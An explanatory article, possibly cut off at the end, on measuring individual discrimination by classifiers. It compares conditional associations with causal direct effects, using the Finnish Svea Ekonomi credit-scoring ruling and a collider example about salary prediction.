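# Measuring individual discrimination by a classifier: direct causal effect or conditional association

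## Two ways to ask whether a classifier discriminated against someone

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past records, that sorts people into categories such as "approve" and "refuse" or "high risk" and "low risk". Banks, employers and courts use classifiers to make or guide decisions about individuals. Laws and policies forbid basing many of these decisions on protected attributes, such as race and sex. Individual discrimination by a classifier occurs when a particular person gets a worse decision because of a protected attribute. It differs from a disparity between groups, which concerns many people and may or may not involve a wrong to any one of them.

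Measures of discrimination fall into two families. One family measures conditional associations, which are patterns in past outcomes. These measures compare how often people in different groups get the favourable outcome, often among people who share features such as salary. The other family measures causal effects, which are how the decision would have changed if someone had set the attribute that defines the groups differently. The two families sometimes give different results for the same person, so an auditor has to know which one fits the complaint.

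*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) describes a simple complaint that we can use to define all of these measures. A woman who earns 35,000 a year and has 7,048 in her account applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's classifier turns her down, and she complains of sex discrimination.

Let A stand for sex, with A = 1 for a woman and A = 0 for a man. Let X stand for the other features that go into the classifier, here salary and account balance, and let Ŷ stand for its output, with Ŷ = 1 for an approval. Then Ŷ = f(A, X) for some function f. In Alvarez and Ruggieri's own version, the bank's function does not take A as an input, and much of what follows depends on whether it does. Y without the hat is the recorded outcome, such as a past borrower's repayment or a person's actual salary. A bank may well train f to predict Y, but a finding about Y may not hold for Ŷ.

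### Comparing approval rates

The simplest score is the difference between the two groups' approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

The upright bar means "given", so the left-hand term is the share of women the bank approves. When the score is zero, the classifier satisfies statistical parity. If 100 women and 100 men apply and the bank approves 40 of the women and 60 of the men, the score is −20 percentage points. That gap is a reason to question the bank, but it is weak evidence about whether the classifier discriminated against the woman with 7,048 in her account, because the men may have earned more.

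The usual repair is to compare like with like. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, who studied the algorithms that help American judges decide whom to hold before trial, define conditional statistical parity this way: among people who match on a limited set of "legitimate" factors, the rule detains the same proportion of each group. Their example of such a factor is the number of prior convictions. For the loan, write L for the legitimate factor, say salary band, and the score becomes

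P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, L = l) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, L = l)

with one value for each band l. Here are the same 200 invented applicants, split into two bands.

| Salary band | Women approved | Men approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16 of 20 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 0 |
| Low | 24 of 80 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 0 |
| Everyone | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | −20 points |

Within each band there is no gap, and all 20 points come from the women's lower salaries. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) treats these two scores, the raw and the conditional, as the core group measures for its legal analysis. Whether the conditional score of zero shows that the bank didn't discriminate depends heavily on who chose L. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey of such measures, warns that the choice of legitimate attributes is very sensitive and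 can let the decision maker game the system. A bank can make almost any gap disappear if it may condition on enough features that differ between men and women. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also note that it is hard to find legitimate features that aren't at least partly correlated with race and other protected attributes.

A second weakness matters more for a single complainant. The zero in the low band is an average over 120 people. The bank could have refused some of those women because they were women, favoured others for the same reason, and still ended at 30% for each sex.

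Situation testing comes closer to measuring discrimination against an individual. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes the field method that gave it its name. Pairs of research assistants with the same qualifications and experience, but of different sex or age, apply for the same job, and the investigator compares the results. In the version for data sets, the auditor finds the k women and the k men whose records most resemble the complainant's, then subtracts the men's approval rate from the women's. With k = 5, if the bank approved one of the five women and four of the five men, the score is 20% − 80% = −60 points.

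*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) classifies this as a measure of direct discrimination because each complainant gets her own score. Alvarez and Ruggieri see another advantage in using several neighbours instead of one, because courts want evidence that rules out chance. Still, the score is a conditional association like the others, since nobody has changed anything about the woman or her ten neighbours. If the bank's classifier also uses years in the current job, which the auditor's file doesn't include, the four successful men may have been in their jobs longer, and the −60 points may have nothing to do with sex.

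### Chains, forks and colliders

Whether a difference in rates reflects an effect depends on what causes what. A causal graph shows this by drawing each variable as a point, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A path is any run of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Only some paths produce an association between the variables at their ends. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path can remove or create that association, depending on which of three shapes the arrows form at that variable.

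In a chain, A → M → Ŷ, the attribute affects a mediator, M, which in turn affects the decision. For the refused woman, the chain runs from sex to salary to the loan decision. Sex does influence the decision through this chain, but conditioning on salary blocks that influence, because among people on the same salary, sex no longer predicts the decision by this route. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) uses the best-known example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 34% of the women, yet the rates within each department were about the same. Department was the mediator, so the overall figures include the influence that ran through the choice of department, which the departmental figures leave out.

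In a fork, A ← Z → Y, a third variable causes both of the others, and it is a confounder. Binkyte and colleagues imagine a company that people suspect of hiring by political belief. Wealthier candidates tend to be more conservative, and wealth also buys better universities and costly training, so conservatives get hired more often even if nobody at the company cares about politics. The association is real and the effect is nil. Conditioning on wealth blocks the path. (Not much causes a person's sex, so forks of this kind are less of a worry for the loan applicant than they are for a claim about political belief.)

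A collider has the arrows reversed, as in A → C ← Y. A and Y both cause C, and the path between them is blocked until the analyst conditions on C. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that an analyst can cause bias by leaving out a confounder or by including a collider. In the guide's example, two risk factors may be unrelated in the general population but negatively associated among hospital inpatients. If either one is enough to put a person in hospital, an inpatient who lacks one is more likely to have the other.

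Xu and colleagues give the general rule, called d-separation. A set of variables blocks a path if it includes the middle variable of a chain or fork on that path. It also blocks the path if the path contains a collider and the set includes neither the collider nor anything the collider causes, directly or indirectly. So an auditor can't safely control for every column in the file, because each extra column may block one path and open another.

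A single variable can be both a mediator and a collider. Suppose an applicant's home state affected both which Berkeley department she chose and whether she got in. Department would then be a mediator on the path sex → department → admission and a collider on the path sex → department ← home state → admission. Comparing men and women within a department closes the first path but opens the second, because men and women who chose the same department may differ in home state.

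### A suburb that links race to salary

Colliders are the least intuitive of the three shapes, so a numerical example helps. Alvarez and Ruggieri extend their example to a complainant who is non-white as well as female, so the refused woman here is black. For this example only, A is race, with A = 1 for black and A = 0 for white.

She lives in a town of 100 white and 100 black people. Half of each group earn a high salary (Y = 1), and race has no effect on anyone's salary. Everyone who is white or earns a high salary lives in one suburb, B, and everyone else lives outside it.

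| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| In suburb B, high salary | 50 | 50 |
| In suburb B, low salary | 50 | 0 |
| Outside B, high salary | 0 | 0 |
| Outside B, low salary | 0 | 50 |

Across the town, 50% of each group earn a high salary, so the difference in rates is zero. Suppose an auditor compares only people who live in the same suburb. In suburb B, 50 of the 100 white residents (50%) and all 50 black residents (100%) are high earners, so the conditional score is +50 points. Judging by that score, being black seems to give people a large advantage in pay, although race has no effect on pay in this town.

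The graph is race → suburb ← salary. White people live in B whatever they earn, but black people live there only if they earn a lot, so you can infer that a black resident of B is well paid. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* studies this situation, where an analysis is restricted to one level of a binary collider, and notes that the restriction can also change the strength of an existing association.

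The same-suburb comparison can also reverse the direction of real discrimination. Suppose that only 20 of the 100 black people earn a high salary, because employers discriminate. Across the town, black people are now 30 points behind white people. But in suburb B the black residents are still all high earners and the white residents are still split evenly, so the same-suburb score remains +50 points, wrongly indicating an advantage for black people.

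If 35,000 counts as a low salary in this town, the refused woman lives outside B, and no white people live outside B. The same-suburb comparison therefore gives no answer for her, because there is no white person there to compare her with. All these figures concern Y, what people actually earn. They don't show how a classifier trained on such a town would treat her.

### Setting the attribute instead of observing it

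The other family of measures is based on interventions. The notation do(A = a), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) uses in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, means setting A to the value a, overriding whatever normally determines it. In the graph, this removes the arrows into A and keeps the arrows out of it. P(Y = 1 | A = 1) is the rate of Y = 1 among people who have A = 1, whereas P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) is the rate there would be if A were set to 1 for everyone.

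Conditioning on suburb B selects the 150 people who live there, while the intervention do(suburb = B) moves all 200 people there. Moving house doesn't change anyone's salary in this town, so half of the black people and half of the white people in B would then be high earners, and the 50-point gap would disappear.

The total effect of A is the change in the outcome when A switches and everything downstream of A changes along with it:

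P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0))

If being a woman lowers salaries and lower salaries cost people loans, that route counts. (Researchers have ways of splitting the total effect among its separate paths, but they need stronger assumptions.) The controlled direct effect shuts those routes off by fixing the other variables as well. In general form, with y short for the favourable outcome Y = 1, it is

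CDE(x) = P(y | do(A = 1), do(X = x)) − P(y | do(A = 0), do(X = x))

Xu and colleagues use this quantity as a fairness score for one individual with features x. To audit a classifier, they replace Y with Ŷ and count a prediction as fair when the size of the effect is below a threshold the regulator chooses.

Two invented banks show how the effects can differ. The first bank adds salary and balance, subtracts 4,000 if the applicant is a woman, and lends if the result is at least 40,000. The refused woman's total drops from 42,048 to 38,048. The second bank does not use sex and lends if salary plus balance is at least 45,000, so it refuses her as well.

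To find the direct effect, we change her sex to male and keep her salary and balance the same. The first bank now lends, since 42,048 exceeds 40,000, so the direct effect of being a woman is 0 − 1 = −1, a lost loan. The second bank still refuses, so the direct effect there is zero. To find the total effect, we also need to know what she would have earned as a man. In Alvarez and Ruggieri's equations, sex affects both salary and balance, and her male counterpart has a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852, for a total of 64,648.

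| | As she is | Sex changed, salary and balance held | Sex changed, salary and balance change too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank that subtracts 4,000 for women | Refused | Approved | Approved |
| Bank that makes no use of sex | Refused | Refused | Approved |

The direct effect distinguishes the two banks, but the total effect doesn't. Whether this favours the direct effect is disputed. Alvarez and Ruggieri would object to the middle column because it takes the influence of sex on salary and balance for granted. They prefer a comparison with the better-paid man, in the spirit of counterfactual fairness. However, that comparison depends on equations for how sex affects earnings, and they acknowledge that there is no ground truth for such a model, only an agreed view of the problem.

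Measuring the direct effect on Ŷ requires much less. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, observe that a model's inputs cause its predictions, however badly the model represents the world. An auditor who can send records to the classifier can therefore measure the effect with a flip test, which means running the classifier twice on one record, changing only the protected attribute, and comparing the two outputs.

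The size of the effect depends on the x at which the auditor holds the other features. At the first bank, only women whose salary and balance total at least 40,000 and less than 44,000 are denied a loan because they are women. A woman with a total of 30,000 would be denied even if she were a man, and a woman with 60,000 gets the loan anyway. Pearl points out that the effect generally depends on the held values in nonlinear systems, and that the analyst must choose them carefully. He also distinguishes this controlled effect from a "natural" one, which holds each person's other features at the values they would take under the starting value of the attribute. The distinction hardly matters for a complainant, because the obvious values to hold are the ones on her own application, and the two effects are the same at those values.

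A conditional score can correctly measure the direct effect. If the auditor's X contains every input to f other than sex, and the file includes men with exactly her salary and balance, then the approval rate is f(0, x) among those men and f(1, x) among women like her, and the difference is the direct effect on Ŷ. The score can be wrong when the auditor conditions on features that are coarser than the classifier's or different from them, or when the question is about Y and one of the controls is a collider.

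### Three questions that need different measures

A good part of the quarrel over measures comes from running together questions that have separate answers.

The refused woman wants to know *whether the attribute changed this decision*. Her question concerns one output at one x, and CDE(x) for Ŷ expresses it directly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) addresses a closely related question about software that scores job applicants, namely whether the scorer's own use of features that stand in for protected attributes changed a specific decision. It points out that an auditor can answer this with query access alone, without a causal model of the world.

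*Does the attribute change decisions on average?* A bank deciding whether to retrain its model may care more about this question. Grabowicz and colleagues average the individual direct effects over the whole population's features and call the result the marginal direct effect. If 5% of all applicants have totals between 40,000 and 44,000, the first bank's marginal direct effect is −5 points. This average can be zero even when the attribute changes individual decisions. Suppose the bank took 4,000 off the totals of women with small balances and added 4,000 to those of women with large ones. The gains and losses could cancel, but the woman with 7,048 in her account would still have lost her loan because of her sex.

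*Do the groups fare differently?* The difference in rates measures this, as do comparisons of how often a classifier errs in each group. The answer is logically independent of the answers to the other two questions. The second bank doesn't consider sex, so sex has no direct effect on its decision about any applicant, yet it will approve fewer women than men wherever women earn less. The first bank could approve both groups at equal rates if its female applicants happened to be richer than its male ones, while still docking each woman 4,000.

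This suggests that an auditor who has to say whether a protected attribute changed one person's decision needs a direct effect, and that a conditional association is good evidence only where it can be shown to equal that effect. Some legal language supports this. Pearl quotes an American appeals court, which held in 1996 that the central question in an employment case is whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines interventional fairness in nearly the same way: a person's outcome does not change when the protected attribute changes and all legitimate, task-relevant features stay constant.

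Some cases seem to count against the thesis. Grabowicz and colleagues describe a loan clerk who wants to charge non-white applicants more interest but never learns their race, because the applications arrive online. So the clerk sets the rate by neighbourhood. Changing an applicant's race while holding the postcode fixed would not change the interest rate. The direct effect of race is therefore zero for every applicant, even though the clerk has discriminated.

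## A Finnish loan refusal that turned on sex and language

Svea Ekonomi, a credit company operating in Finland, knew its applicants' sex and mother tongue and used both in their credit scores. That makes its case easier to judge than that of the loan clerk, who never learned anyone's race. In July 2015 the company refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a thinly populated rural area, who was trying to buy building materials from an online shop.

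When he asked why, the company first replied that it owed him no reasons, then that it had relied on a rating from a credit scoring service, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. The company conceded that such services don't look at individual applicants' creditworthiness and that the result may seem unfair to them. The man went to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year.

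The company based the refusal on its own records, a national register of payment defaults, and a score. The man had no defaults in either set of records, so the scoring system used factors such as his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue. It set the points for each group according to the percentage of people in that group with poor credit histories. Men got fewer points than women because they default more often, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. The company didn't check the man's income, and the application had no question about it.

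After failing to settle the matter, the ombudsman took it to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. In decision 216/2017 of 21 March 2018, the tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021) explains that the company would have to pay if it didn't change its policy within six months. Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, describes the finding as direct multiple discrimination, meaning direct discrimination on several grounds. Svea Ekonomi's country manager objected that no outside body should define a lender's criteria. The company said it would appeal but never did.

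The Data Protection Ombudsman later ordered the same company to change how it handled personal data, as EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) describes. This order is easy to confuse with the tribunal's decision. It came under data protection law and concerned, among other things, an upper age limit for credit, whereas the buyer of building materials had lost points for being young.

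### Ten points, and sometimes a loan

According to AlgorithmWatch, the tribunal found it remarkable that the man would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. These are direct effects of sex and language on the decision, and a flip test can measure them because the system scored applicants by a fixed rule. With A = 1 for a woman, as before, and x for the man's language, age, home and clean payment record, the effect of sex is f(1, x) − f(0, x) = 1 − 0 = 1.

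The evidence on his home and age is weaker. The company gave him fewer points than it would have given someone from a more urban area, but the published accounts don't establish that a town address alone would have got him the loan. An applicant can lose points and still get a loan. Suppose, for example, that a scorecard requires at least 50 points.

| Trait | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
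| Sex | Man, 10 | Woman, 20 |
| Mother tongue | Finnish, 10 | Swedish, 25 |
| Home | Countryside, 10 | Town, 20 |
| Age | Under 40, 10 | 40 or over, 20 |
| Payment default on file | Yes, −40 | No, 0 |

The refused man scores 40 on this scorecard. Changing any one of his first four traits would raise his score to 50 or more, enough to get the loan. The comparison below shows his score and those of two other men, along with the score each would get as a woman.

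| Applicant | Score as a man | Score as a woman | Decision as a man | Decision as a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refused man | 40 | 50 | Refused | Approved |
| The same, but living in a town | 50 | 60 | Approved | Approved |
| The same as the refused man, but with a default | 0 | 10 | Refused | Refused |

Being a woman adds 10 points to any applicant's score. This changes the decision only for people who would score at least 40 but less than 50 as men, which on this scorecard means young, rural Finnish speakers with no defaults. An auditor can't tell from the 10-point difference alone whether a particular man was refused a loan because of his sex. But looking only at decisions would miss the disadvantage of the man in the town, who is approved by a margin 10 points smaller than that of an otherwise identical woman.

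A lower credit score may matter legally even if nobody has been refused a loan. In Estonia, someone who had worked on a credit risk model complained that it gave women higher scores. The company that sells the scores replied that it makes no credit decisions and only gives lenders an estimate of the risk of default. In *Soo kui demograafilise tunnuse kasutamise lubatavus krediidiriski hindamisel* (2026), Estonia's equality commissioner (Soolise võrdõiguslikkuse ja võrdse kohtlemise volinik) rejected that defence because lenders use the scores, which therefore affect people's access to finance. This is an equality body's opinion and not a court judgment, but it treats an effect on the score as enough to object to, even without evidence that a borrower was refused.

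Changing one trait at a time can also miss discrimination that depends on a combination of traits. Suppose the lender on the invented scorecard raises the pass mark to 60. The refused man would now score 50 if he were a woman and 55 if he were a Swedish speaker, so neither change alone gets him the loan and each effect on the decision is zero. But a Swedish-speaking woman with the same home, age and record scores 65 and gets it, so his sex and language together led to the refusal. The Finnish ombudsman had asked the tribunal to consider this possibility. A statement published by Equinet shows that the request covered gender, age and language "and their combined effect". An auditor should therefore test combinations of protected attributes as well as single ones.

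### The statistic about men

The scoring system rested on a conditional association. With Y = 1 for a borrower who repays,

P(Y = 1 | A = 0) < P(Y = 1 | A = 1)

or, in words, men repay less often than women. Suppose this is true, and that 94% of men and 97% of women repay (invented figures). Nearly everyone in both groups repays, and the statistic gives no clue whether this man is one of the 94 or one of the 6. His income and debts might have, but the company didn't look at them.

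The tribunal took much the same view. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, by the legal scholar Holli Sargeant and the statistician Måns Magnusson, quotes its view that checking creditworthiness means "the assessment of an individual's credit behaviour, credit history, income level and assets". A lender may not base the decision solely on a model of how other people behave.

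Better data about men wouldn't fix a further problem. The statistic describes whether past borrowers defaulted (Y), but the man is complaining about what the company decided in his own case (Ŷ). He could accept every figure about male defaults and still say that the company refused him because he was a man, since those figures explain why it counted his sex against him.

Lenders can reasonably reply that a true group statistic can improve their predictions when they know little about an applicant. The Estonian company told the country's Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner that using sex and age meant fewer safe borrowers looked risky and fewer risky ones looked safe. Sargeant and Magnusson also note that Svea Ekonomi's credit was tied to single online purchases, for which detailed background checks are difficult. A lender who argues on these grounds that using sex was worthwhile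 concedes that sex changed the decision. Whether the law excuses the lender depends on the country and the attribute.

### Direct discrimination and the "but for" test

Estonian law follows the usual European pattern. Direct sex discrimination occurs when someone treats a person worse because of their sex than they treat, have treated or would treat another person in a similar situation. The "would treat" matters a great deal. The refused man doesn't have to find a real woman with his age, language, address and payment record whom the company approved, because the law accepts an imagined one as his comparator. A flip test of sex produces this comparator, at least where the sex entry can change on its own. (For race, people dispute what the right comparator is.)

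British law defines direct discrimination as less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic. Sargeant and Magnusson set out two tests of causation in this law. The first is whether the consequence would have occurred but for the act, and the second is whether the act was a substantial enough cause for the law to attach responsibility to it. For an algorithm, the "but for" test is whether this person would have received the same decision but for the protected attribute. If the direct effect is nonzero at the refused man's own x, he would not have received the same decision.

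Sargeant and Magnusson point out, though, that legal causation is less formal than the causal effects in the machine-learning literature, and that courts have applied it flexibly to messy human decisions. A flip test is very good evidence on the factual half of the legal question, but a judge still has to decide the other half.

In British law, the lender's intentions are irrelevant to direct discrimination, and there is no general defence of justification, however sensible or benign the policy. Indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage, can be justified. Finnish law seems to have been more open to justifying direct discrimination. Svea Ekonomi argued that different treatment isn't discrimination if it is based on legislation and pursues an acceptable objective by proportionate means. The tribunal agreed that assessing creditworthiness was an acceptable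 objective but rejected the means.

The closest American idea is disparate treatment. Sargeant and Magnusson say it focuses on whether the attribute was an input to the decision and on the decision maker's intent, and that a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason can excuse it. They think this focus on inputs is why computer scientists often just delete the protected attribute from the data, which doesn't always protect a lender in Britain.

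### When a true difference between groups may count

Direct discrimination law forbids worse treatment because of a protected characteristic even if the groups differ in risk. Insurers in Europe could set premiums by sex until 2012, when the European Court of Justice's *Test-Achats* ruling ended the practice. The ruling didn't depend on men and women being equally risky to insure. But the law makes exceptions. British financial firms may use age when pricing risk, including the risk that someone won't repay a loan, and some insurance decisions may be based on reliable actuarial data.

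Sargeant and Magnusson apply this distinction to the Finnish case. They write a lender's model as p̂(y | x), its estimate of the probability of outcome y for someone with features x, and divide the features into protected, legitimate and non-legitimate. A legitimate feature belongs in a true account of who repays. The tribunal's examples include income, spending, debts, assets and type of employment contract. Svea Ekonomi's model used almost only protected attributes, and the tribunal objected to each on separate grounds.

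| Trait | The tribunal's objection |
|---|---|
| Sex | EU law bars it as an actuarial factor in financial services |
| Mother tongue | Scoring by language divides people on ethnic lines, with no compelling reason |
| Residence | The company gave no evidence that figures for an area indicate one resident's ability to repay |
| Age | Age might be relevant for young people with little credit history, but the company hadn't used it that way |

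AlgorithmWatch reports a stronger view, that nobody can deduce ability to pay from an address, even with statistical methods. The narrower view is easier to believe, since repayment rates may well vary from place to place.

Sargeant and Magnusson then turn to the model's estimation error, which is the gap between its estimate and the true probability for a person:

ε = p̂(y | x) − p(y | x_true)

Here x_true stands for all the features that matter, including those the lender never recorded. A model satisfies what they call conditional estimation parity if, among people with the same legitimate features, its average error is the same for every protected group. They conclude that Svea Ekonomi's model failed because it ranked Finnish and Swedish speakers differently even when their legitimate features matched. Since the tribunal accepted no legitimate difference in creditworthiness between these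 groups, the gap had to be error.

The last step is doubtful because it infers a fact about repayment from a ruling about what lenders may consider. Suppose the invented repayment rates hold even among men and women with the same income, debts and employment. A model that predicts exactly 94% for such men and 97% for such women makes no error on average for either group, so it satisfies conditional estimation parity. If the lender requires 95%, it will refuse all the men and approve all the women. Sex decides each case, and on Sargeant and Magnusson's own account of British law, a real difference in repayment doesn't justify this. The direct effect detects the discrimination, but their measure doesn't. Their measure is more useful for an attribute such as age, where the law sometimes permits decisions based on real differences and an auditor needs to know whether the model has exaggerated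 them.

### The same decision for each applicant

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, offer a definition that fits the refused man's complaint better. They imagine a regulator who has to certify a bank's lending software. The regulator lists the sensitive variables, S, such as sex and ethnicity, and may also accept some allowed variables, W, which the bank can use even though they are correlated with the sensitive ones. The software is fair to an applicant whose allowed variables have the values w if

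Ŷ under do(S = s), do(W = w) is the same for every s

and it is fair overall if this holds for every applicant. Because s covers every combination of the sensitive variables, the definition catches the man who loses his loan to sex and language together.

Most other causal definitions require only that the probability of a favourable decision be equal. Individual gains and losses can cancel out, leaving the probabilities equal, just as they can leave a marginal direct effect of zero. Chockler and Halpern can require the same outcome for each person because the bank knows all the inputs to its software, so there are no unknown inputs to average over.

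Choosing which variables to allow is harder. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a bank approves anyone who asks for a small amount or has a high salary, and women have low salaries. A woman who asks for a large amount is refused. If she were a man, she would have a high salary and get the loan, so the software counts as unfair. But if the regulator allows salary, her salary stays low when her sex changes, so the decision stays the same and the software counts as fair. Chockler and Halpern expect the bank to argue that business necessity justifies allowing such a variable, and they accept that people will dispute the regulator's choices.

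Allowing a variable can also make fair software unfair. Suppose the bank lends to anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, that women have low salaries and low impulsivity, and that men have high salaries and high impulsivity. Everyone gets a loan. If the regulator now allows salary alone, changing a woman's sex raises her impulsivity but leaves her salary low, so she loses the loan. If the regulator also allows impulsivity, changing her sex no longer affects the decision. The definition ranges from the total effect, when no variables are allowed, to the controlled direct effect, when all variables except the sensitive ones are allowed. Svea Ekonomi couldn't have defended itself by asking a regulator to allow salary, because it had never collected applicants' salaries.

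Checking one complaint is much easier than certifying a whole system. Software with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs has 2^1000 possible applicants, far too many to test. For a single applicant, the regulator gets the inputs from the bank, verifies them, and reruns the software with each combination of sensitive values. On the invented scorecard, with sex, language and age as the sensitive variables and residence held fixed, that takes eight runs. Lenders could run the same test on their own models. But the *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers’ creditworthiness* (2026) by FIN-FSA, Finland's financial supervisor, found that some credit institutions had not assessed whether their scoring criteria were lawful under equality legislation, eight years after the tribunal's decision.

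## Salary classifiers that use a person's suburb: the argument from colliders

Rerunning Svea Ekonomi's software with only the applicant's sex changed would have exposed the discrimination. Xu and colleagues argue that this kind of flip test can miss discrimination in other cases. In their example, a company's classifier predicts employees' salaries from race, education and suburb. Changing only an employee's race never changes the prediction, yet the classifier predicts a high salary for white people twice as often as for equally educated black people. Xu and colleagues attribute this disparity to the suburb variable, which they take to be a collider.

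The argument matters in practice because people still propose flip tests for real audits. An auditor who follows *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* replaces the protected features of a job application with those of a privileged group, reruns the scoring software, and flags the decision if the new score falls on the other side of the pass mark. Reviewers then start with the flagged decisions whose scores moved most. Xu and colleagues call their version the naive situation test because it simulates the paired job applications that investigators once sent to employers.

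### What the auditor knows

The auditor in their scenario is an independent authority that can send records to the company's model and read the outputs. It has some audit cases, the people whose treatment it wants to check. It has neither the training data nor a representative sample of the population, but it can look up summary statistics in sources such as a census. Auditors are often in this position. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) likewise assumes a regulator, consulting firm or group of users who can query a language model but can't see its weights or training data.

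The authority also has a regulatory policy in the form of a causal graph. Xu and colleagues assume that this graph includes every direct cause of the outcome, here salary, and that the company uses all the legitimate factors in it. The company may also have added variables that aren't in the graph, such as suburb, to make the model more accurate.

### Six employees in two suburbs

The example has six people, all with a high level of education.

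| Race | Education | Suburb | Predicted salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | High | A | Above 50,000 |
| Black | High | A | Above 50,000 |
| White | High | A | Above 50,000 |
| Black | High | B | 50,000 or less |
| Black | High | B | 50,000 or less |
| White | High | B | 50,000 or less |

Let A = 1 for black and A = 0 for white, as before, and let Ŷ = 1 for a predicted salary above 50,000. (Suburb A has nothing to do with the protected attribute A.) The flip test gives

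f(1, high, suburb A) − f(0, high, suburb A) = 1 − 1 = 0

f(1, high, suburb B) − f(0, high, suburb B) = 0 − 0 = 0

so it finds no discrimination against anyone. But two of the three white people have a high predicted salary, compared with one of the three black people. Everyone has the same education, so the difference at equal education is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, or about 33 points against black people.

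Xu and colleagues consider the second comparison correct because suburb is irrelevant to what a person should earn. In their graph, race and education affect salary, and race and salary affect suburb. Salary affects suburb because people live where they can afford to, but moving to suburb A does not raise anyone's salary.

Comparing people within a suburb can make being black look like an advantage, as in the invented town where white people and high earners shared a suburb. If employers also underpay black people, this false advantage offsets the real disadvantage. In the six-person table, the two cancel exactly. Binkyte and colleagues also warn that colliders distort measurements of discrimination, though their example concerns which people get into the records.

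The same worry applies to other audits that control for a model's inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* includes a test for opaque rankings that takes the ranking and the protected attribute, removes the part of each that the recorded features explain, and measures the association that remains. If one of those features is an effect of the outcome, removing its influence could create or hide an association, just as comparing people within a suburb does. This reasoning treats salary as a cause of where people live. Whether it also applies to the classifier's own output is a separate question.

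### The fairness score

Xu and colleagues want a score that the collider can't distort, so they use the controlled direct effect, CDE(x), replacing Y with Ŷ when they audit a classifier. The decision is fair if |CDE(x)| < τ, where τ is a threshold chosen by the regulator. If τ is 0.1, switching race must change the probability of a high salary by less than 10 percentage points. The absolute value counts effects in either direction, so favouring a black employee by 33 points would also fail the test.

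X includes suburb. This is consistent with the complaint about holding suburb fixed, because the score sets suburb by intervention, which keeps the path through the collider closed.

They also discuss "redline variables", which are effects of the protected attribute that can act as proxies for it. If a company leaves race out of its model, the auditor should treat these variables as the protected ones. Suburb fits this description, since race affects it. But the model in the salary example uses race, and suburb enters the argument only as a collider.

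### Why not counterfactual fairness?

The best-known rival is counterfactual fairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a, and for any other value a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here U stands for the unrecorded background facts about a person, and the subscript A←a′ means that A takes the value a′ in the causal model. To apply the definition to a black employee, an auditor would infer what she can about U from the employee's record, change the employee's race to white, recalculate everything that race influences, and run the predictor on the result. This differs from finding a white employee with the same features, because changing the employee's race may also change the employee's features.

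Xu and colleagues reject this measure for practical reasons. The recalculation requires a full causal model and knowledge of the background facts, and their auditor has neither. They reject path-specific effects on similar grounds. Nabi and Shpitser (2017) develop this approach in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, treating discrimination as an effect of a sensitive variable only along certain causal pathways. An auditor could use such a measure to object to race → address → hiring while accepting race → qualifications → hiring, for example, but would have to reason about counterfactuals.

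The drawback of this choice is that the direct effect treats any limit racism placed on a black employee's education as given, just as it treated the refused woman's lower salary as given in the loan example. The practical objection shows only that the auditor in this scenario can't make the comparison that counterfactual fairness requires, so that comparison may still be the right one.

### From interventions to ordinary records

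Nobody can assign people a race and a suburb and then see what they earn. The central result of the paper, Theorem 2 in its full version, replaces the interventions with conditional probabilities that an analyst could estimate from ordinary records:

P(y | do(A = a), do(X = x)) = P(y | A = a, D = d)

D stands for the parents of Y other than A, meaning the other variables with an arrow directly into Y, and d stands for their values. The theorem assumes causal sufficiency, which means that any common cause of two variables in the graph is also in the graph.

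The proof uses do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. It begins with the variables that Y affects. In the salary example, suburb is such a variable. Setting a person's suburb removes the arrow from salary to suburb, and afterwards suburb has no connection to salary except through variables that someone has also set. One of the rules lets us delete an intervention in that situation:

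P(y | do(race), do(education), do(suburb)) = P(y | do(race), do(education))

We couldn't delete suburb if we had only observed it, because learning that someone lives in suburb A gives us evidence about their salary, whereas moving them there doesn't.

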